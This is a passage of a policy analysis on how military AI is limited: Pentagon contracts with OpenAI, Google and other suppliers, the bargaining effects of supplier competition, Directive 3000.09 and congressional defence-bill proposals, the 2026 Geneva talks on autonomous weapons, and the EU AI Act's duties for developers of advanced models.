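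Google's contract is classified, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes the account of its limits to an anonymous source. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reproduces the clause that The Information reported. The clause says that the parties do not intend the system for mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that it "should not be used" in these ways. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment and may express only a hope. The oversight condition could apply to autonomous weapons alone or to both uses. If it applies to both, the clause would allow mass surveillance of Americans with proper supervision. Google's public statement, which 9to5Google quotes, has the same ambiguity.

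The larger difference is who controls the safety software. OpenAI says that it keeps full discretion over its own, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The argument that technical safeguards make up for weak contract wording is much less convincing for Google, because the government can ask it to change those safeguards.

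| Supplier | What the public knows about the limits | Who controls the safety settings | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Clauses that the company published, including the additions of 2 March | OpenAI, by its own account | Much of the contract, including the section on oversight |
| Google | One clause, from an anonymous source | Google, which must help change them on request | The official text |
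| xAI | Lewin's statement that its contract cites existing law and agreed "safety mechanisms" | Unknown | The wording of the limits, if there are any beyond the law |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | "Lawful operational use", on terms that Fortune (2026) calls similar to Google's | Unknown | The wording |
| Reflection, Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown | The wording |

The documents released in September do not fill these gaps. They contain nothing like OpenAI's oversight section for Google or xAI, but those companies may have one, since The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. The documents do show that in the original contracts of July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer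 at OpenAI, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products. She wanted independent assessments.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a contract can reveal what a military system can do. Publishing a ban on spying on Americans seems less likely to help an enemy, and OpenAI has already published part of one. Mulligan first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a questioner, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former national-security lawyer at the Justice Department, thought only releasing the contract could settle what it meant. He suspected OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand it differently.

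### Changes after May

In July 2026 OpenAI published general principles for its national-security work. It said it would not support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade legal oversight, or high-stakes decisions "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", including decisions about the use of force. The February summary had ruled out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but the new wording would permit an autonomous weapon if OpenAI considered its human supervision appropriate. OpenAI plans to build a record of decisions under the principles, similar to case law. This could make the meaning of "appropriate" more precise over time, but outsiders could rely on the precedents only if OpenAI published them.

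In an accompanying post, OpenAI repeated the three contractual restrictions and called them consistent with the new principles. They are consistent if the contract still has the stricter limits and the principles set a minimum for other work. OpenAI can change the principles alone because they are company policy, but it would need the Pentagon's agreement to change the contract. OpenAI also wrote that companies should inform decisions about military AI and "not make them alone", and it supported legislation on the riskiest uses.

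OpenAI's stated limits had not changed by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Zier, who leads the company's strategic initiatives in national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Her experience may help OpenAI judge which limits the Pentagon can work under. It also gives the company another close connection to the customer whose conduct it has to monitor.

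### What competition does to each supplier

The Pentagon sought several suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called it a priority to avoid depending on a single vendor. Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon better alternatives if talks with any one of them fail.

In the earlier bargaining example, a buyer and a supplier could create 10 units of value together and each would get 4 elsewhere, so a deal gained them 2 units. Suppose the supplier now insists on a limit that reduces the buyer's value by 1 unit and brings the supplier no money. The total falls to 9, still more than the 8 they would get separately, so both can gain from a deal that includes the limit. Then a rival offers the buyer a similar model without the limit, and the buyer's alternative rises to 5.5. The buyer and supplier would now get 9.5 separately, more than the 9 they could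 create together with the limit, so the supplier must drop the limit or lose the sale.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's objection to this kind of calculation is weaker here. In their analysis, an alternative matters only if a party would take it, and the Pentagon had just shown that it would. In the example without the limit, they predict that the buyer gets 5.5, because it would leave rather than accept an even split of 5.

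The order of the deals partly fits this reasoning. OpenAI negotiated while the Pentagon was losing the only frontier model then running on its classified networks, and says it obtained full control over its safety software. Google signed two months later, when the Pentagon had more choice, and agreed to change its settings on request. But xAI had signed a classified deal before OpenAI did, so OpenAI was not the only alternative in February. Google may also have cared less about keeping such control.

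Competition also weakens enforcement, because it lowers *c*, the customer's loss when a supplier leaves. If OpenAI's safeguards raise the chance of discovery to three in five but ready substitutes cut the loss from OpenAI's departure from 10 units to 2, the expected loss from a breach is 0.6 units, less than the 1 unit in the case with poor monitoring and no substitute. Reflection, which DW describes as a maker of open-source AI, could lower the loss further, because a customer can generally run an open model on its own computers, and the developer then has no service to switch off.

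Suppliers would regain some bargaining power if they all insisted on the same limit, because the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching suppliers. OpenAI moved toward a common limit when it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Google's reported terms, two months later, were looser than OpenAI's.

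## Congress and the Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's contract bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Congress has passed no general law on such weapons, so the main rule is the Pentagon's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. In 2026 Congress began considering whether to put parts of the directive into law.

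### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after activation, even when an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets an operator has selected, although it may find and track them itself and decide when to fire.

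Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to destroy a particular column of tanks that a scout has found. The drone is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. If the officer instead tells it to search a valley for an hour and destroy any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous. The directive does not treat a model of tank as a specific target group, so the drone selects the targets.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not require a person to approve every attack. The officer who picked the valley, the hour and the model of tank has exercised some judgment, and the Pentagon may decide that was enough. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop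 or prompt the operator for more input.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require test plans and a preliminary legal review. A second review comes before the military fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. By then, tests must have covered realistic conditions, operators must have training in the weapon's limitations, and engineers must have shown that they can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behavior. A weapon that has changed substantially since its approval goes through both reviews again.

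All the reviewers work for the Pentagon, including Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic. Insiders are in some ways suited to the job because they can see classified test results and know how the military will use the weapon. But they also want the weapon, and the directive does not require them to convince anyone outside the department.

The Pentagon's rules exempt several kinds of weapon from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; operator-supervised weapons that fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones; and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Michael had cited a drone swarm approaching a base as a case where waiting for a person could lead to deaths. The rules already allow an automatic defence against such a swarm without senior review, as long as an operator can step in and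 stop it.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of one of the reviewing officials. A waiver removes the main check on whether a weapon meets the general requirements for human judgment and testing, though those requirements still apply. The directive does not define urgency, set an end date for a waiver or require anyone to tell Congress, although other laws could require a report. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might also be able to waive the review, since no statute requires it.

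The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software that suggests targets to a person, such as Maven. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, blamed Maven and the officials behind it more than Claude for the strike on the school in Minab (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In his account, Maven was relying on old information, because the school had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. If he is right, a person could have approved the strike without violating the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

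### A rule the department can rewrite

The directive does not ban any weapon, as a Pentagon official said when the department released the current version (Breaking Defense, 2023). Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. An autonomous weapon that attacks people is allowed if it passes the reviews or gets a waiver. The limit Anthropic wanted was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's policy, even though the Pentagon cited existing policy as a reason the limit was unnecessary.

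President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it. Trump's instructions do not make clear whether the new version should be looser. He wanted the military to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to use AI that is reliable and controllable.

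The Pentagon has already revised a related document, its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. The change was made in April, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new version envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine isn't classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe current practice, since the passages are about the future. But they show that the department expects its practice to change, and the public might not hear about a change until a journalist obtains the document.

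### The proposals in the defence bill

Congress sets policy for the Pentagon each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal year 2026, which is already law, required a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the models the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The draft for fiscal year 2027 would go further by restricting what the military may do with AI.

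The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft in June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the AI sections largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft would write the directive's review process and "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, and it specifies some of what that judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

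The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose targets for a nuclear strike that a person then orders. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning that in a separate bill, which the committee did not adopt.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also forbid the military to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Taken literally, this ban is broader than the clause OpenAI added to its contract in March, which covers only intentional surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The ban would also apply whether the government bought the data or collected it. But the Arms Control Association considers the draft's protections against surveillance less specific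 than those in other Democratic senators' bills, and exceptions could narrow them considerably.

The committee also adopted a requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. His separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines this as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the setting a weapon operates in, to supervise and stop it, and to ensure that it complies with the law. But people need to be able to supervise and stop a weapon only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that this requirement does not apply to a missile with no radio link, because no one can supervise it after launch.

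Other parts of Kelly's bill are stricter than the directive. The Pentagon could not field a weapon capable of attacking without human supervision until its director of operational test and evaluation had certified it. The director's office would have to test the weapon against jamming and deliberate deception. The bill has no waiver clause, and its design rules also apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon operates, which should include target-selection software like Maven. The committee draft also gives the testing office a central role, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

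Kelly would require the Pentagon to report to Congress twice a year on its autonomous weapons and to brief the defence committees in secret on anything that had gone wrong. The briefings would draw on a central record of incidents, including cases where a system chose a target against its commander's intent but nobody fired. Kelly would also protect operators from reprisal for raising concerns. The committee draft includes a similar record of failures and near misses.

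| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who may waive it | How Congress would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, in force | The deputy secretary, for the senior review | The directive requires no report to Congress |
| Senate committee draft | Approved in committee, with no vote by the full Senate | Uncertain, because codifying the current review could preserve its waiver | Partly through the record of incidents |
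| Kelly's separate bill | Introduced, with parts adopted in the committee draft | Nobody, though its design rules apply only as far as "practicable" | Reports and classified briefings twice a year |

Kelly's bill protects operators from retaliation but gives suppliers no similar protection, and the Arms Control Association describes none in the committee draft. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company should be able to block the military's use of an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads can exempt a supplier for up to a year. They must report the exemption to two White House advisers but need not tell Congress. If Congress enacted the committee's limits as described, a company that insisted on stricter ones could still lose its contracts.

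Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House version, by contrast, would require updates to Pentagon policy on AI and autonomous weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, members of the House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. That would help close the gap over Maven. The magazine was describing the committee's version, which the full House could have changed before passing the bill.

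### Where the bill stands

None of these limits was law at the start of December 2026. The House passed its bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate has not passed a bill. A motion to begin debate on its committee's version, S. 4784, failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists another motion on 27 July, but the Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November.

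Senate Democrats blocked the bill in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks. Kelly had already voted against it in committee because of its cost and because Trump had gone to war in defiance of Congress. Democratic senators had written most of the AI limits in the bill. Putting such limits in the defence bill risks delays like this, because a few pages on AI then depend on votes about a war and a budget of more than a trillion dollars.

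Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take control from Republicans on 3 January 2027. Staff from the two armed services committees are now negotiating a compromise. The final bill was still pending on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add export controls on AI chips to it. If Congress does not finish by 3 January, both bills expire and the new Congress will have to start again.

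Starting again might suit supporters of the limits, since Reed, who co-wrote them, is in line to chair the Senate committee. But Trump could veto the result. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new totals at 259 or more in the House and 56 or more in the Senate, so the limits would need either Trump's consent or substantial Republican support.

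The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use more of these weapons. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Creating such a command requires a law, which the Senate draft would provide. But Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the officials in charge wrote on 30 November that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. They want the command to begin operating by October 2027, whether or not the limits have become law by then.

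### The case for a statute

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, so a company that insisted on a limit could not lose the sale to a rival that offered to go without it. In the earlier bargaining example, the supplier had to drop its limit because a rival's offer without it was worth 5.5 units to the buyer. If the law imposed the limit on every sale, reducing each sale's value to the buyer by 1 unit, the rival's offer would be worth only 4.5. A deal between the buyer and the original supplier would then create 9 units, more than the 8.5 they would get in total without one, so the supplier could make the sale with its limit in place.

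If Congress banned a use, the "any lawful use" clauses in existing contracts would no longer cover it, and nobody would have to renegotiate.

Statutes are also harder to change than directives, because repealing a law takes a vote in both chambers and normally the president's signature. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Kelly's provision would effectively override a looser directive. This is true of its specific requirements, such as keeping records of target selection, but less so of "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a law that leaves the phrase undefined would let the Pentagon keep deciding what it means.

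The remaining advantage of legislation is public debate. Voters can read a bill and see how their representatives voted, while the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling them. Elected legislators also have a better claim than a company's executives to decide how far the state may go in watching its citizens or delegating the use of force, a point Amodei partly accepted. But there has been little debate so far. The full Senate has never discussed the AI provisions on the floor, and committee staff are writing the compromise.

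### Objections and replies

AI changes faster than Congress usually legislates, so a legal requirement that made sense for the models of 2026 could obstruct a safer system in 2028. The directive's new yearly review may keep up better. But Congress also takes up the defence bill every year and can correct mistakes then. It can put the main limits in the statute and leave technical standards to the Pentagon, as Kelly's bill does with testing. This would address most of the concern about outdated law, though the 2027 bill shows that the yearly bill can be deadlocked for months.

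The terms are also vague. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A law that uses a disputed term might ban a useful missile defence or miss a dangerous targeting program. Legislators can partly avoid this by regulating functions they can describe, such as whether an operator can stop an attack. They could also distinguish weapons that fire at people from those that fire at objects, as the directive's exemptions already do. The word "appropriate" is harder to defend because it leaves the most important decision to the department that the law is supposed to restrain, though its flexibility probably helped both parties accept the Senate draft.

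Any limit on the military is hard to enforce because evidence of a breach will often be classified. Congress is better placed to enforce one than a supplier is, because its defence committees can receive classified briefings, while Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. The committees would still depend largely on what the Pentagon chose to record and pass on. Kelly's protection for operators who report problems would help, as would a well-funded testing office. The public would learn much less and would have to trust the committees to act on what they heard.

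The most serious objection to a law on autonomous weapons is that the executive may not obey it. According to War on the Rocks, the administration has responded to parts of the 2026 defence act either by denying that Congress can limit its power or by refusing to comply. Congress also passed sanctions on Russia in September, and Trump has already issued a waiver in Moscow's favour. The Russia waiver is a reason to leave waivers out of a law on autonomous weapons, or at least to make Congress approve them.

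The article replies that Congress can withhold money, investigate and impeach. Withholding money is the most practical of these. The stopgap law that funds the Pentagon until 11 December generally bars it from starting new programmes, and Congress could put similar conditions on funds for a weapon that lacks certification. Congress can also pressure particular officials. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet its objectives. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes two sections limiting travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael's post.

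In 1986 Congress reorganised the military's command structure over the Pentagon's objections and created a special operations command that the armed services had resisted. It is less certain that Congress would enforce a limit on AI in the middle of a war. Legislators, unlike Anthropic's executives, have to face voters. If they cut off money for a weapon that troops already rely on, they could be accused, as the Pentagon accused Anthropic, of withholding a capability from soldiers who needed it.

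## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A limit set by an act of Congress would restrict only American forces. Governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing an international agreement on autonomous weapons. Panama has the same right to refuse a text there as the United States, so these talks are closer than any earlier case to a negotiation between legal equals. In November 2026 the countries agreed to work on a text for two more years, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

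### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty through which states prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols set the rules for particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

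The Convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. They decide by consensus, so a single party can block a new protocol, the opening of negotiations on one, or even the procedure for a meeting. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the parties have passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. They added a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

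This negotiation has no shadow of hierarchy, because no authority above the states can impose a rule if they fail to agree. A government content with existing law can wait. Its outside option is the status quo, under which it may build any autonomous weapon that the general law of war allows, so it will consent only to a text it likes at least as well. Countries that want a ban have a poor outside option unless they are willing to make a treaty without the others.

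### What the experts agreed in September

In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without specifying what kind of instrument. The group met for 30 days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, but the elements have no legal force.

The report contains an agreed description of an autonomous weapon. Such a description had "long eluded us", the American delegate said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting that month. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Shortly before the group adopted the final version,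 In den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designer intended. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he also said that a weapon is autonomous only if the system itself picks what to attack within a class of targets, and not if personnel have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction.

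A description this broad seems to cover automatic missile defences as well as machines that hunt people, so few governments would accept a ban on all of them. The negotiators have therefore worked on a text that prohibits some systems and regulates the rest. The prohibitions apply to systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. For other systems, the text calls for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, an understanding of a weapon's likely effects, and accountability.

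Using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal, so the prohibitions add little, like the clauses in OpenAI's original contract that repeated existing rules. Turkey's delegate stated for the record that every "must" in the text refers to obligations that states already have. The agreement still has some value, because a government that has accepted it will find it harder to claim later that the law does not apply to a new machine.

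### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross also favours a two-part approach, but its prohibitions would change the law. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot predict. In a working paper for the experts' last session, ICRC (2026) proposed confining the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a farmhouse becomes a military objective only if, for example, the enemy stores ammunition in it. Software can probably learn to recognise a tank, but to attack the farmhouse lawfully, it would have to determine what people were doing inside.

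Under the ban on targeting people, an army could not send a drone to hunt enemy soldiers on its own, even if it hit nobody else. Opponents can object that soldiers are lawful targets and that an accurate machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened recruit would. Russia's delegate argued more generally that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. But soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a machine has to recognise this from a camera image in seconds. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. This is a good reason to treat people differently from tanks, at least until tests show that machines can make them. The Red Cross proposal would still permit the automatic missile defences that Emil Michael wanted.

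### The dispute over human control

In Geneva, the major powers disagreed over how much a common text should specify about human control of weapons. None of them argued for weapons without any human control. Russia called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

The draft on the table at the start of September specified a good deal. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists its main components:

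- oversight by a responsible chain of command;
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of attacks;
- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission;
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Under these rules, an officer could still send a drone to spend an hour searching a valley for tanks. But if it found none, the drone could not move on to the next valley on its own. Turkey read the draft as allowing a weapon to act by itself within limits a person had authorised, and said the draft did not require constant direct control.

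The text became shorter during the last week. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch explained that he removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of the paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports further cuts and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The final version omits design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to humanitarian law rather than to international law as a whole, which would have included human rights.

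A week later, France listed elements that were still missing, including limits on a system changing its own mission. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human control. The wording on human control is also ambiguous. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to qualify both control and judgment, but delegates described the final text as requiring "control and human judgment". Taken literally, this might let software exercise control while a person supplies judgment. Italy's delegate said that humans could exercise both "directly or indirectly". Like the Pentagon's undefined "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording gives each government considerable room to approve its own weapons.

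### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty, and the Guardian reported that they wanted to finish within a year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short schedule, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

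Accounts differ on who stopped the talks. The Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia but also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. The Swiss broadcaster RTS named the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement, and Reuters also named Israel.

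These reports are compatible if Russia did most of the obstructing while the others shared its opposition to a treaty. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). But under consensus one objection is enough, so the proposal would have failed without Russia if either of the other two had maintained its objection. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted about a dozen opponents. Turkey had said in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

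The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Anews quoted Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, telling reporters that a binding agreement was "still open; it's not closed".

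The result is a small advance on the previous review conference, in 2021, which told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots. The parties are now supposed to produce an instrument, starting from an agreed set of elements. But they have not decided whether it will be legally binding, whether to ban weapons that target people, or how closely to define human control. Any state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028. The United States had asked in September for a mandate of several years with more time for legal and technical work, and it received much of what it wanted.

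### The vote in the General Assembly

In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The Red Cross described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. A similar resolution had received 156 votes the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The committee decides by majority, so no country could block the resolution, but it isn't binding. The Convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states are outside it and have no say in its decisions.

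Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, but by September only 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. Of those 76, 70 were parties to the Convention. They made up a majority of the parties, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot adopt a proposal if any other party objects.

### Whether consensus binds the major powers or gives them a veto

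A rule on autonomous weapons will achieve little if the countries that build the most of them ignore it, and governments are presumably more likely to follow rules they helped to write. India defends the Convention because it brings the major military powers together with a wider membership. South Africa, which wanted a mandate to negotiate, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere. The experts' report supports their case to some extent, because Russia, China, India and the United States all accepted the same description of an autonomous weapon.

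The opposing view is that consensus lets the most reluctant state decide what the text says, or block it altogether. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that in 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted observers, so they had to hold their annual meeting informally. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "fundamental changes" to the experts' text at the last minute.

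Even after every party has agreed to a protocol, it binds only those that go on to accept it, so consensus alone doesn't bind the major powers. Russia could let a protocol pass and never join it, so it doesn't need a veto to avoid new obligations. The veto lets it stop the other 127 parties from adopting a protocol that might isolate Russia or put pressure on countries that buy its weapons. The consensus rule therefore works mainly as a veto when the goal is a binding treaty. It has done better at producing shared definitions, which require governments to give up much less.

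Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties require a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 supporters would form a majority. But the conference would probably also have to adopt the protocol by consensus, so a single state could still veto the protocol even though it couldn't stop negotiations from starting.

### Treaties made without the major powers

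Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate a treaty outside the Convention. Governments frustrated with the need for consensus did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and no single country could block either treaty. More than 160 states joined the mine treaty and more than 100 joined the one on cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

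Both treaties contain a clear ban that those three powers would never have accepted, and have made the weapons less acceptable even to some countries that did not sign. The treaties are weakest where a member borders a hostile country that has not joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure and be harder to check. Inspectors can identify a landmine by looking at it, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and a government could change that software overnight. Countries that fear their neighbours would therefore have more reason to suspect cheating. The treaty could still stop its members from buying weapons that target people, but it would give them little assurance about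 other countries' weapons.

### Companies in the talks

Companies had no formal part in the experts' work, as far as the public record shows. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office's page for the year's meetings, lists no working papers written by companies and no side events hosted by them, though Stop Killer Robots organised one event with investors. When In den Bosch thanked those who had contributed expertise, he mentioned states, international organisations, civil society and academics. Some companies may have advised their governments privately.

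Governments protected some of industry's interests anyway. Turkey put on record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data, and India warned against stigmatising new technologies. Removing design and development from the text also spared developers the provisions that would have affected them most directly.

Keeping companies out of the talks limits their influence over rules they would profit from weakening. But the negotiators were arguing about whether weapons should be predictable and explainable, and developers have much of the evidence on how predictable and explainable AI models can be. Governments could require developers to share test results with the experts without giving companies any say over the text. A treaty would apply to most developers only through national law, so if the United States didn't join, American companies could keep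 supplying the Pentagon as before.

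## The European Union: a code drafted with developers and enforced by the state

The European Union can usually pass a law that binds all 27 of its members with a weighted majority of their governments and the consent of the European Parliament, whereas a single government can stop a weapons treaty in Geneva. In 2024 the EU passed the AI Act, which sets broad safety duties for the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then appointed outside experts, who consulted the developers, among others, and worked out the details in a code of practice. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act. The Act does not cover military AI.

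### The duties and the code

The strictest duties for model developers apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Commission's concerns include chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations, Steptoe explains, and the Commission can add others.

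Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

- test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

These are mainly development limits. The article doesn't specify which tests are enough or how far a developer must reduce a risk, and the code is meant to supply that detail. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk.

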